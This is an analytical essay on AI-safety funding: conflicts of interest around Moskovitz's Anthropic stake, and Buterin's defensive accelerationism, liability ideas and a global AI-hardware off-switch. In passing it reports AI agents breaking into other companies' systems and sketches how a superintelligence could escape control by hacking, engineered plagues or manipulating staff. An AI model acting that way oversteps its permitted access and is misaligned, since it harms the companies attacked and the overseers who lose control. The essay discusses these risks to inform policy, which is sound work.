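Moskovitz told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing". People who defend such investments usually argue that the world is safer with a cautious company among the leaders, that investors can influence it from inside, and that the profits can pay for safety work.

Anthropic has some claim to be cautious. It had a safety team before it had a product, and it warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But the argument works only if the AI race is safer with Anthropic in it, and even a careful competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. Some early supporters had understood that the company would not push the frontier forward, and it now builds some of the most capable models. Steven Adler of Guidelight told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most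 likely company to get everyone killed". He was reporting other people's opinions, which may reflect Anthropic's lead as much as its conduct. The company with the strongest models has the most opportunity to cause a disaster, and anyone who wanted a cautious company at the frontier had to accept that risk.

This argument is also hard to reconcile with Moskovitz's defence of the OpenAI grant, which is that it did little harm because OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere. Anthropic's founders could probably have done so too, since they had excellent reputations and their first round also attracted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In that case, Moskovitz's investment did little to put a cautious company at the frontier. If they couldn't have, he can take credit for the company's caution only if he also accepts some responsibility for adding another competitor to the race.

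Safety-minded investors might still be better owners than the people who would otherwise have bought the shares, provided that owners have some say, but they have little at Anthropic. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), an outside shareholder can sue over a suspected breach of the trust's rules only after holding at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year. At the flotation price, $7.7 billion is about half a per cent of the company. Even if the couple's former stake has doubled since Bass valued it, it is far below the threshold.

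These rules were presumably meant to keep investors who only want profits from overruling the company's mission, but they limit investors who want more safety just as much. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI is already dangerous. Moskovitz may have had more influence in private as a board observer, though an investor who could persuade the company's leaders privately to slow down would have less reason to make the request in the New York Times.

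The profits are the best argument for the investment. If Bass's figure is right, the stake could pay for 19 years of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at the estimated 2025 rate of $400 million a year. Some philanthropists call this approach "mission hedging". A donor who fears rapid AI progress buys shares that will rise if it happens, and so has the most money when the danger is greatest. If progress is slow, or governments restrain the industry, the shares do badly but the donor needs the money less urgently.

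The hedge works only if money can still improve AI safety when the shares pay off. Much of the useful research takes years, so extra billions may help little if the most dangerous systems are only months away. The hedge also depends on what the owner does with the money. Moskovitz said in 2023 that any returns would go back into philanthropy, but as long as the nonprofit has no public name, outsiders can't check how much goes to AI safety.

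### Whether the share price pays for the alarm

Bass thinks the investment has corrupted the whole field. In a post in September 2026 he called for Congress to investigate what he calls the Anthropic Network. Amodei wants outside evaluators to assess the risks of AI models and has proposed METR for the job. But Bass says METR relies on funders whose wealth is mostly in Anthropic stock, so it "cannot afford" to hurt the company. The same funders support journalism about the dangers of AI, for example through the Tarbell Center. Bass argues that this journalism creates demand for regulation and excitement about Anthropic's models, which raise the share price and so give the funders more money to spread alarm.

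The grant records support only part of this. Tallinn, an Anthropic shareholder, is paying for METR's grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But METR has also had other funding, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of donors that the conference organiser TED brings together. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. Bass's claim that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll" is therefore wrong, even on his own account of where the money comes from.

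Redwood Research, a safety group that Coefficient Giving supports with a $36 million grant, would be a better example for him, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other organisation to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Someone at Redwood who wanted to protect its funder's investment would have had a motive to be hard on OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. Nobody has shown that this happened, but an investigator should disclose that sort of conflict. However, Open Philanthropy was already funding Redwood in 2021, when Moskovitz's wealth came mainly from Facebook and his Anthropic shares were worth comparatively little. Profits from Anthropic can't be why he started funding AI safety, because the funding came first.

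Bass also assumes that alarm is good for the share price, but investors are divided on that. Some of those interviewed in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) thought Anthropic's warnings were useful publicity before a stock market listing. But Paul Kedrosky said some investors feared the warnings could prompt the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute their shares. Since then the government has stopped the public release of one of Anthropic's models, which is unlikely to have helped sales.

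Warnings about AI would serve Anthropic's shareholders only if they concerned AI in general and left Anthropic looking like the safe choice. The record doesn't fit that very well. More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it went public to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI, and people close to donor-funded groups have been among the company's harshest critics.

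### When safety groups depend on AI valuations

Stan makes a more careful version of Bass's argument, writing that independent scrutiny "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". The dependence will probably grow, because more donors with AI wealth will soon join Moskovitz and Tallinn. Berger told Semafor in September that new AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. He compared this to four or five Gates Foundations. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated at least $37 billion.

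There are now definite promises to give away some of this money. Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the flotation price, and the company plans to put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund, as Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees also want to give, but can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Global health and animal welfare groups hope to receive some of the money, and may well get most of it. But even 2% of Berger's $40 billion would give AI safety $800 million a year, about twice what Coefficient Giving is estimated to have spent on it in 2025.

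Moskovitz has wanted more donors for years, and these would make the field less dependent on him but no less dependent on Anthropic. Having ten donors does less to make a safety group independent if all ten made their money at the company it evaluates. A fall in the share price could hit all of them at once, and they may also have friends at the company or still work there themselves.

The shares are volatile too. Nolan reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. A charity can't hire and dismiss researchers fast enough to match such swings. Funders could protect their grantees by selling some of the stock, investing the proceeds more widely and promising grants several years in advance. This would also weaken the conflict of interest, because a group with three years of guaranteed income has much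 less to fear from publishing a report that hurts Anthropic.

### Whether shareholders go easy on Anthropic

Some safety advocates have the opposite worry from Bass. They think funders with a stake in Anthropic will hesitate to support campaigns, laws or research that could seriously damage it. This can happen without anyone giving an order, because an applicant who knows where the money comes from may choose a less confrontational project, and a programme officer may prefer not to recommend one that embarrasses the funder. Habryka described staff at Open Philanthropy making similarly cautious guesses about Moskovitz's reputation.

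This suspicion is hard to test, because a grant that nobody applied for leaves no record. Both men have funded PauseAI Global, which wants to halt Anthropic's work. Moskovitz's grant was small compared with a stake worth billions, but a funder protecting an investment would have had no reason to give the group anything.

Tallinn's position is also evidence against a simple link between shares and opinions. He has more to gain personally than Moskovitz, who gave his stake away, but he has taken the harder line. He signed the 2023 pause letter, which Moskovitz did not sign, and he now wants training to stop altogether. He had doubts about his investment early on, telling Semafor in 2023 that Anthropic cared more about safety than other AI companies did, but that he wasn't sure it, or anyone else, should be working with something so dangerous. He still did not sell all his shares, and a critic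 can fairly say that he has profited from the activity he wants to ban. But the moratorium he is asking for would probably cost him a large part of his fortune.

Personal ties may influence funders more than shares do. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy for years, is married to Anthropic's president and went to work for the company in 2025. Funders can give away stock much more easily than they can stop trusting their friends, and a grantmaker who knows Anthropic's founders well may sincerely believe they deserve the benefit of the doubt.

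### "Slow down and stop racing"

On the day Anthropic went public, the New York Times published a statement from Moskovitz, an early backer of the company, saying that "A.I. is moving too fast" and that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing."

The statement is good evidence that Moskovitz is willing to criticise Anthropic by name. He chose a moment when many people would notice, and he could easily have declined to comment. He and Tuna had also given up their personal profit almost two years before, when the stake was worth a small fraction of what it is worth now, so they can't have done it just to get better press for the flotation.

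The statement is weaker evidence about what Moskovitz would do if slowing down became expensive. It had no visible cost to the nonprofit, since the shares closed well above the flotation price that day. The proposed slowdown would also apply to every leading company, leaving Anthropic's position among its rivals much the same, and Anthropic had itself been calling for slower development. Moskovitz didn't say whether he would support a law or a damning evaluation that hurt Anthropic but spared its competitors, which would be the harder case.

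The statement also doesn't make Moskovitz's grantees more independent. An evaluator he funds may feel freer to criticise Anthropic after reading it, but the evaluator's budget still depends on the same assets. He could do more for his grantees' independence by naming the nonprofit that owns the stake and asking it to sell. The buyers would probably care less about safety than he does, but this would hardly matter because shareholders have so little say at Anthropic.

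## Defensive accelerationism: what Vitalik Buterin proposed

Moskovitz and Tallinn have both ended up asking AI companies to slow down. In November 2023, Buterin complained instead that the AI safety movement's main message to developers was "you should just stop", while effective accelerationists told them they were already heroes. He wanted to give people who like building things something better to build. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed an alternative called defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that favour defence and spread power, and being more careful with the rest.

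### Four meanings of one letter

The "d" in d/acc stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. Defensive technologies make it easier to protect people than to harm them. Decentralised ones work without a single company or government in charge, and democratic ones help large groups make decisions together. "Differential" means that some technologies should arrive before others. In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin defined the idea as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

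The four often go together. A village with its own solar panels can keep the lights on when somebody attacks the national grid, and no distant authority can cut it off. But they can also conflict, as Buterin's own examples show. Email providers need strong defences against spam, which has made email less decentralised, because small services are very hard to run and a few big companies now dominate. Carbonvote, a tool that Ethereum's users adopted in 2016 to show their opinion on contentious changes, was decentralised because it needed no central authority. But it wasn't very democratic, because it weighted votes by how much ether people held, and a few rich holders dominated the result.

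Democracy can also hinder defence. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, is slower than a single editor would be because it requires agreement among users who normally disagree. During the war in Gaza, some corrections appeared a day late, after most people had made up their minds.

Developing technologies in the right order can conflict with all the other aims. Buterin would develop clean indoor air early, but by 2022 voters were tired of thinking about COVID, and governments lost interest. Holding back a dangerous technology everywhere would take a powerful central authority. He also wants faster progress on brain-computer interfaces, because he would rather people became more capable themselves than built separate AI systems. But a device that reads from and writes to people's minds also creates a new way to attack them.

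Buterin admits that the categories are blurry, and compares "defence" to "freedom", a word people still find useful while they argue about what it covers. That is a fair answer about borderline cases, but it helps less with email, where everyone can see the trade-off and has to decide how much decentralisation to give up for defence. He doesn't rank the four aims, so two people can both follow d/acc and disagree about how much to give up.

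### The argument

Buterin begins with the history of technology. A chart of life expectancy over the past century shows dips for both world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward, but the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine outweigh them all. He therefore thinks even a ten-year delay to technology in general would be extremely harmful. Climate change is his main exception. He is hopeful about it because people have dealt with similar problems before, such as London's smog and the hole in the ozone layer, though only through deliberate effort.

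This history supports restricting technology as well as building it. Countries protected the ozone layer by agreeing to phase out the chemicals that damaged it. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) makes this point in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* and lists asbestos and DDT among the things people have given up or restricted.

Buterin puts AI in a different class from the printing press or the aeroplane because he sees it as a new kind of mind that could overtake the human one. He thinks the closest precedents are humans overtaking monkeys and the origin of multicellular life. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5–10% on average. His own estimate of the chance of a terrible outcome was about 10% in 2023. In a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours he lowered it to 8% or 9%, partly because AI had progressed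 more slowly over the previous year than many people expected. AI has since progressed too quickly for that reason to hold. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny can still accept much of d/acc, since better vaccines and more secure software would be worth having anyway.

His most distinctive claim is that the ease of attack affects how free a society can be. Switzerland leaves much power to its cantons and decides major questions by referendum, and its mountains have helped keep invaders out. On the Eurasian steppe, which has few natural barriers, people had to conquer or be conquered. He therefore wants technology that makes defense easier, as Switzerland's mountains do.

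The examples are rather selective. Afghanistan has plenty of mountains and has seldom been free, and Britain, protected by the sea, conquered much of the world. Buterin has a better argument that doesn't depend on geography. When people can't protect themselves from a harm, they ask an authority to go after whoever causes it. Secure software gives the police less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers, and getting vaccines quickly reduces the pressure to punish people for spreading disease.

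Buterin's proposal assumes that builders can choose the direction technology takes. He points to solar panels, which became cheap because decades of concern about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them. He also gives a smaller example from Ethereum, which is safer when the computers that run it use several different programs, because a bug in one program then can't bring down most of the network. One program, Prysm, once ran on over 70% of the network, and the community deliberately brought its share below 45%. But that community shared an interest in the outcome, and competing AI companies may be much harder to persuade.

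Finally, Buterin fears that if people set up an institution strong enough to control AI everywhere, it might be impossible to get rid of. Even despots used to have limited attention, so their opponents could usually find somewhere to hide, but AI could watch everyone. He says Russian police already let some protests go ahead and then use facial recognition to find the participants. Robot armies would also replace the soldiers who might refuse an order.

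Buterin also ran polls on three platforms, asking whether people would rather have one group monopolise advanced AI or delay it by ten years for everyone. The monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven. Nielsen objected that Buterin's followers tend to like alternatives to state-run money, so they would naturally dislike central control. The polls also offered only two options, so someone who picked delay over monopoly may not want a delay at all.

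### Four areas of defence

Buterin divides defensive technology into physical, biological, cyber and information defence. In physical defence he is most interested in resilient infrastructure, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than from the explosions and radiation. Starlink, the satellite internet service from Musk's SpaceX, kept much of Ukraine online, and he would like something similar for electricity, food and vaccines. Starlink is a mixed example by his own standards, however, because it depends on one company. He is warier of weapons, because people who develop them to help one country may later see them used in a war they oppose.

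Cyber defence deals with acts that any reasonable person would recognise as attacks, such as breaking into a computer. Buterin puts much of his hope for it in zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove a statement without revealing anything else. Many websites try to keep out automated attacks by making visitors, especially those who use privacy software or live in poorer countries, click on pictures of fire hydrants. Instead, a visitor's phone could prove that its owner is a real person with a passport, without revealing which person. The proof would produce the same code each time the owner used it on that site, so an attacker couldn't pretend to be a million people.

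Information defence is harder because people disagree about who the attacker is. Community Notes tries to get round this without appointing anyone to decide what is true. Users write notes on misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. Software then looks for the numbers that best explain all the ratings, roughly according to this formula:

expected rating = rater's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (rater's polarity × note's polarity)

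Polarity is like a position on a political scale, for example from −1 on the left to +1 on the right. Suppose a partisan note has a polarity of +1 and a helpfulness of 0. Raters on the far right will like it and those on the far left will dislike it. If ten times as many right-wing users see the note, it will look very popular in a simple vote, but its helpfulness will still be 0. The system favours notes with high helpfulness, which people like whatever their politics. One of the highest-scoring notes Buterin found corrected the novelist Stephen King, who had posted that COVID was killing over 1,000 people a day when that was the monthly figure.

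### How filters and early warning would change an epidemic

Buterin has worked out biological defence more fully than any other area. In the interview he imagines someone releasing a plague that kills 45% of the people it infects. When nobody is immune, each case infects an average of 18 others (an R0 of 18), about as many as measles.

Most airborne infection happens indoors, and much of it comes from particles that stay in the air after someone speaks or coughs. Filters or ultraviolet lamps could remove the average particle in about a minute instead of an hour. Buterin thinks this might cut the R0 to nine "or even less". The table shows how many people would catch the disease in each generation of spread, starting from one case. The last column uses a more optimistic assumption than his.

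| Generation | No filters (R0 of 18) | Filters (R0 of 9) | Better filters (R0 of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 5,832 | 729 | 27 |
| 5 | 1,889,568 | 59,049 | 243 |
| 7 | 612,220,032 | 4,782,969 | 2,187 |

Suppose each generation of infections takes a week, doctors notice the disease in week 3, and a vaccine takes another four weeks. In week 7, more than 600 million people would catch the plague without filters, and nearly 5 million would catch it with filters that halve the R0. The filters would save an enormous number of people, but the plague would still be growing ninefold every week.

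Early detection would help a lot more. Laboratories can test sewage for unusual pathogens, and software can search social media for sudden increases in posts about feeling ill. Buterin thinks good analysis of public data might have caught COVID a month sooner. If these methods caught the imaginary plague in week 1, the vaccine would be ready in week 5. About 59,000 people would catch the disease that week with filters, or 1.9 million without them.

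Real epidemics are less regular, since frightened people stay at home and a long incubation period would slow each generation of infections. Four weeks is also very ambitious for a vaccine, since the first COVID vaccines took most of a year. Buterin hopes for vaccines that local workshops can make and that people can give themselves as a nasal spray. Sewage tests work best on relatives of a known virus, so they might miss an entirely new one.

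Even so, d/acc is most convincing here. Filters work without anyone ordering people to stay at home, and if anyone can run the detection tools, a government can't easily hide an outbreak. Balvi, a fund that grew out of one of Buterin's donations, has paid for work on ultraviolet light, masks and cheap air-quality testing, and requires its projects to be open source. Buterin thinks many of the missing pieces would need at most $5 billion of government money.

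### Neither full speed nor a pause

Buterin calls d/acc a "subspecies" of effective accelerationism. He shares the accelerationists' impatience with regulators and thinks the slow approval of COVID tests and malaria vaccines did harm. But he doesn't expect the pursuit of profit to lead to the right technologies. He also dislikes the accelerationists' enthusiasm for weapons, which seems to him to require believing that America will always be dominant and good.

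Buterin shares some of the fears behind calls for a pause in AI development, but thinks enforcing one would probably take something close to a world government. People would then try to use that government against other technologies, such as genetic engineering to make humans more intelligent, which he favours and many people oppose. He also asks what the extra time would be for, and part of his answer is defensive technology. D/acc and a pause are therefore compatible in principle, and he has never ruled out slowing down some kinds of AI.

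The idea closest to d/acc is differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. It means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Buterin tells effective altruists that d/acc is a rebranding of this idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. That emphasis changes some conclusions. For example, if a single, closely guarded international laboratory did all the dangerous AI research and released only protective tools, a supporter of differential development could accept it as long as it worked, but Buterin would object that the laboratory had the kind of power he fears.

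### Why both camps liked it

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, thought the essay might be the only thing that Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account that warns about extinction, had both shared approvingly. Buterin had asked people on both sides for comments beforehand, including Tallinn and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

Buterin explained that he took two fears seriously, that AI might kill everyone and that it might create a totalitarian world government. Wiblin suspected that much of the disagreement over AI is about trust in authority. People who expect governments to abuse their power will reject central control of AI even if they agree that AI is dangerous. Wiblin, who grew up in a well-run Australia, tended to trust authorities, and Buterin replied that he came from "Mother Russia".

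Wiblin also offered a more cynical explanation, that everyone liked the essay because Buterin hadn't taken a side on whether to slow AI down. Buterin replied that there are many choices besides speed, including which tools developers build. He's right, but people could praise the essay without giving anything up, and within months the two camps were fighting over SB 1047.

Nielsen admired the essay for not reducing everything to one principle, but he had several objections. He thought it would be very tricky to decide which technologies are defensive, because most have more than one use and many nuclear powers describe their weapons as defensive. Buterin has a similar worry about how people will use the label. He says that when he recommends something to Ethereum developers, about 10% of the response is a change in behaviour and the other 90% is people redescribing what they were already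 doing.

Nielsen's question about money is harder to answer. Safety also benefits people who haven't paid for it, so markets supply too little of it. The companies that made COVID vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Buterin said in the interview that funding was one of the two main criticisms he heard, and he had no general solution. (The other was that his plan suits a world with 50 years to prepare and not one with five.)

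Nielsen was most concerned about what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that are easy to make and could destroy civilisation. He thinks that if any exist, people can be safe only by not discovering them, and d/acc offers no way to ensure that.

The computer scientist Wei Dai liked the framework but suspected that AI favours attackers, because it will speed up many kinds of research at once and a single field in which attackers have the advantage might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Buterin answered that a strong defence in one area can make up for a weak one in another. Cannons defeated castles, but it isn't clear that war as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. This argument is reassuring about weapons that leave the victims time to adapt, but much less so about one that could kill nearly everyone the first time it is used. Other readers on the rationalists'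 forum were divided. One pointed out that the plan couldn't unite people who think some technologies also have to slow down, and another asked for a one-paragraph summary of the guiding principles.

The cryptocurrency publication Unchained gave the essay a friendly review, but its reviewer saw d/acc as a new name for the left-wing libertarianism common among Ethereum's supporters, and placed Buterin much nearer to the accelerationists than to the effective altruists. The reviewer was also pleased that Buterin had, in their view, given little attention to "sci-fi fantasies" about destructive AI. But Buterin included a section headed "Existential risk is a big deal" and warned that a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors.

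### What people built under the name

In May 2024, Matt Clifford (2024) announced a programme for people who wanted to start defensive technology companies in *Introducing def/acc at EF*. Clifford had led the negotiations for the British government's AI Safety Summit the year before, and co-founded Entrepreneurs First (EF), which pays talented people to look for a business partner and an idea. He wrote that the world can either "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating a dangerous technology, or "strengthen the shield" by building better defences. He chose the second because it is useful whatever one thinks of regulation.

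Participants received a stipend for 12 weeks. EF could then invest $125,000 for 8% of a new company and another $125,000 that would convert into shares later. It would also give the founders 12 more weeks of help. The programme began in London that September. Speakers and advisers who had agreed to take part included Eric Schmidt, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND.

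Clifford's "def/acc" kept Buterin's focus on defence but largely dropped the rest of his proposal. Clifford's announcement doesn't mention decentralisation. He wanted tools that governments could use against terrorists and criminals, and gave better missile defence as an example of a shield. Buterin was uneasy about military technology. These changes probably made the idea easier to sell, because governments can pay for defence and few customers will pay extra for decentralisation.

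The programme's known results are modest. Clifford's website says that he ran it in 2024 and lists some of the companies Entrepreneurs First (EF) has funded, but doesn't connect any of them with def/acc. Some of the founders may have built useful companies since, but no public record shows whether the programme made anyone safer. EF's *AI Security Hackathon*, a later event in London, had similar aims and suggested projects such as detecting AI-generated voice fraud, but mentioned def/acc only in Clifford's biography. Clifford now leads international affairs at Anthropic.

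Ethereum's supporters stayed closer to Buterin's original proposal. On 14 November 2024, the Ethereum Foundation's Devcon conference in Bangkok included a one-day summit on d/acc. Buterin gave a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision* (2024), and joined the closing panel. The Devcon (2024) schedule lists all four values, and the topics ranged from cryptocurrency security and biological defence to decentralised AI and life extension. The summit gave people who were already sympathetic a chance to meet. Life extension is hard to describe as defence, though, so the term had already begun to cover more than it first did.

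Supporters are still working on Nielsen's questions. In *d/acc Ecosystem*, Kevin Owocki asks which technologies count as defensive, how anyone could measure the harm they prevent, and where funding is lacking. Owocki works on Gitcoin, which funds projects in the Ethereum community, so he would be well placed to know if someone had answered these questions.

AI companies now provide some of the money for defence. TechInformed reports that OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, which plans to map the biological threats AI could make possible and develop treatments in advance. Red Queen Bio doesn't use the d/acc name, but it does the kind of work Buterin asked for. An AI company has a good commercial reason to pay for this, since a disaster involving its models could ruin the company. But the investment also gives OpenAI a financial interest in the defences against its own technology,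 which does little to spread power in the way Buterin had in mind.

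## Whether defensive accelerationism can deal with superintelligent AI

Air filters and secure software can protect people from attackers of roughly human ability, but a superintelligent AI might get past every such defence at once. People prepare for the attacks they can imagine, so they could secure every hospital and power station and still lose to a method nobody had thought of. The AI would need to find only one weakness in their defences. If a superintelligent AI could do this, faster work on defence is welcome, but people still have to limit the AI itself.

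One reply is that the defenders would have AI too. They could use it, for example, for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program lacks certain flaws. Such a proof holds however clever the attacker is. But it covers only the specified properties, and it doesn't stop an AI from talking an employee into handing over a password. Defenders who rely on an AI as capable as the attacker also have to trust it, which brings back the original problem. Good defences would still make it harder for an AI to do serious damage, and might stop the weaker systems that come first.

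### Keeping people in the loop

Buterin's answer in 2023 was to keep people involved in what the AI does. *My techno-optimism* includes a section titled "A happy path: merge with the AIs?" Developers would first build AI as a tool and avoid highly autonomous agents. Virtual reality, wristbands that read muscle signals and brain-computer interfaces would then let people and machines exchange information in milliseconds instead of seconds. The eventual superintelligence would combine people and machines, so humanity would not have lost control to it.

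Buterin himself saw that tools alone wouldn't be enough. Unless a world government watched every small group with a laptop, he wrote, someone would eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people. In the hour a person spent thinking, such a machine could do about six weeks of nonstop human thinking. A faster connection to the brain would not help much, because the person would still need an hour to think. The machine would have to do most of the thinking, and its human partner would approve conclusions without being able to check them. Similarly, in chess, a strong player working with a program could beat the program alone for some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, but today's programs gain almost nothing from human help.

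Competition also works against this plan, since a company can work faster without people in the loop. AI companies have built more and more autonomous agents since 2023, including the OpenAI agents that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026. Brain implants are developing much more slowly, and so far they mainly help paralysed people communicate or move a cursor. Even if merging worked, it wouldn't stop somebody else from building a separate superintelligence first. The plan therefore needs a way to hold back autonomous AI in the meantime, and Buterin later admitted that in 2023 he had offered only "vague appeals" on that point.

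### Who would pay for the damage

He tried to do better in his January 2025 essay, *d/acc*. The criticism he had found most compelling came from people in the AI safety community, who warned that AI might match humans in about three years and become superintelligent three years later. That would leave too little time to build the defences he wanted. He therefore asked which rules he would support if the risk was high and superintelligence might be only five years away.

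He worried that regulation becomes outdated quickly. SB 1047 covered models that cost over $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had since trained one of the best models for only $6 million. He also worried that governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules, because he thought militaries were the most likely to build a catastrophic superintelligence.

Buterin's first proposal was liability, which would let people sue over harm that an AI causes. He liked holding users responsible, because they decide what an AI does and would then want tools that follow their instructions. User liability would also give companies less reason to spy on customers or shut out whole countries. The problem is that a user may be anonymous or have no money. Buterin thought critics exaggerated this, since the average customer of an AI company has money and would demand products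 that didn't expose them to lawsuits. But he accepted that the law might also have to cover deployers, who offer AI as a service, and developers, who build it. Their responsibility would depend on how much control they kept, so people who publish a model for anyone to use would bear less of it.

Buterin also suggested holding the owners of hijacked equipment liable. If an AI broke into a university laboratory and used its machines to make a dangerous virus, the victims could sue the university, so every laboratory would have a reason to secure its machines. This is probably the proposal closest to the spirit of d/acc, because it would encourage defence without telling anyone how to do it.

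Liability works best for accidents that leave both a victim to sue and a defendant who can pay. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent a disaster that kills a billion people than one that bankrupts it. If everyone died, there would be no lawsuit. Liability could make AI companies more careful in general, but it is weakest against the danger that prompted Buterin's question.

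### A switch for the world's AI hardware

Buterin's second proposal was what he would choose if he became convinced that liability was too weak. He wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thought a year of emergency effort could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. Governments could start by making owners register their hardware and verify its location. He also described a more advanced method, which would work like this:

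1. Manufacturers put a secure chip into all new industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices.
2. Every week, three major international bodies each issue a digital signature. At least one of them has no military ties.
3. The secure chip lets the hardware keep running only if it receives all three signatures.
4. If even one body refuses to sign, all this hardware stops, wherever it is.

The same signatures would work for every machine, so the three bodies couldn't shut down one country's hardware and spare another's. It would also be hard to exempt an army. Buterin thought merely having the switch would do developers little harm, and the nuisance of going online every week would discourage governments from extending the scheme to home computers.

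A pause that shuts everything down together is fair, but it would stop medical research and much of the AI-assisted defence work that the extra time is meant for. Any one of the three bodies could threaten to halt a large part of the world economy. That is a lot of power for Buterin to give to institutions, given how much he fears institutions that nobody can get rid of.

Coinlive quotes an opponent of d/acc who called the pause naive because it would need military enforcement, which "clearly won't happen". Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but said the same was true of almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI. His reply doesn't show how to get China and the United States to accept the switch. The switch does have the advantage that only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so governments would not have to start by inspecting millions of buildings.

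Timing is another difficulty, since the secure chip would go only into new hardware. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year and all new hardware has the chip. Old hardware would make up half of the total after one year and a quarter after two. The switch would cover 90% of the total after a little over three years, and 99% after nearly seven. Even if manufacturers had started in January 2025, they would not reach 90% until spring 2028, so governments would have to agree to the switch long before they were sure they needed it.

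### Whether this is still a middle position

Tallinn's priorities also include liability laws and a global off-switch, and he has paid for research on chips that could enforce limits. Buterin's three signing bodies would amount to a veto committee, which is also one of Tallinn's priorities. They differ mainly in that Tallinn wants companies to stop training new models now, while Buterin would build the switch now and use it only if there were signs of serious danger.

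Effective accelerationists could applaud the 2023 essay, but they could hardly accept a device that might turn off nearly all of the world's AI hardware. Buterin still holds a middle position on when to slow down, but he now thinks governments should be able to make everyone do so. He also rejects former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. Buterin wants any limits to apply equally to everyone.

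Buterin and Tallinn may also disagree about how long the limits would have to last. Buterin calls both of his proposals "temporary stopgaps", because he expects laptops to match what a supercomputer could do about five years earlier. He wants to use the time to strengthen defences against the three ways he thinks an AI might take over: hacking computers, creating a plague, and manipulating people. This makes sense if those defences could eventually hold. If no defence built by people can withstand a superintelligence, a two-year pause only postpones the problem, and the world would need something closer to the open-ended prohibition on superintelligence that Tallinn supports.

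### The gift that grew

Buterin had funded AI safety work for years before he made these proposals. His cryptocurrency donations in May 2021 included 13,292 ether to GiveWell, then worth roughly $50 million, and 1,050 ether to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His largest gifts were in Shiba Inu, a joke currency whose creators had sent him a huge number of unsolicited tokens as a marketing stunt. He gave tokens with a nominal value of about $1 billion to COVID relief in India, and others to the Future of Life Institute.

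Buterin expected the institute to get between $10 million and $25 million for its tokens, according to *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (Malwa, 2026). This was a reasonable guess, because selling a large amount of a joke currency usually drives down its price. But the institute got about $500 million, at least twenty times what he had expected. The gift probably accounts for most of the $665 million that Weiss-Blatt attributes to the institute, with the tokens valued at a higher price. Much of her billion-dollar total therefore seems to come from a single gift that was far larger than the donor intended.

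Buterin doesn't much like how the Future of Life Institute has used his gift. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the institute had a broad plan for dealing with existential risks when he made the gift, but later turned to cultural and political campaigning. In March 2026 he said publicly that this approach could have "authoritarian" results, though he supported some of the institute's recent work. He was especially worried that rules to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons might lead to a ban on open-source AI. This could easily happen. Anyone with a copy of an open model can remove its safeguards, so a government that insists on safeguards may forbid developers to publish their models.

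The institute could answer him with the argument he found compelling in 2025, that there may not be time to build defences first. His switch would also need a huge political campaign, since chip manufacturers are unlikely to adopt it voluntarily. Still, he has a consistent reason to prefer the switch to a ban on open models, because the switch would stop large data centres for a limited time, while a ban would permanently restrict who may have the technology.

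Moskovitz can stop funding a group he disagrees with, but Buterin gave his tokens all at once and can now only object. His gift is therefore poor evidence of which AI policies he supports today, though it is good evidence that he was generous in 2021.

### Racing companies and open models

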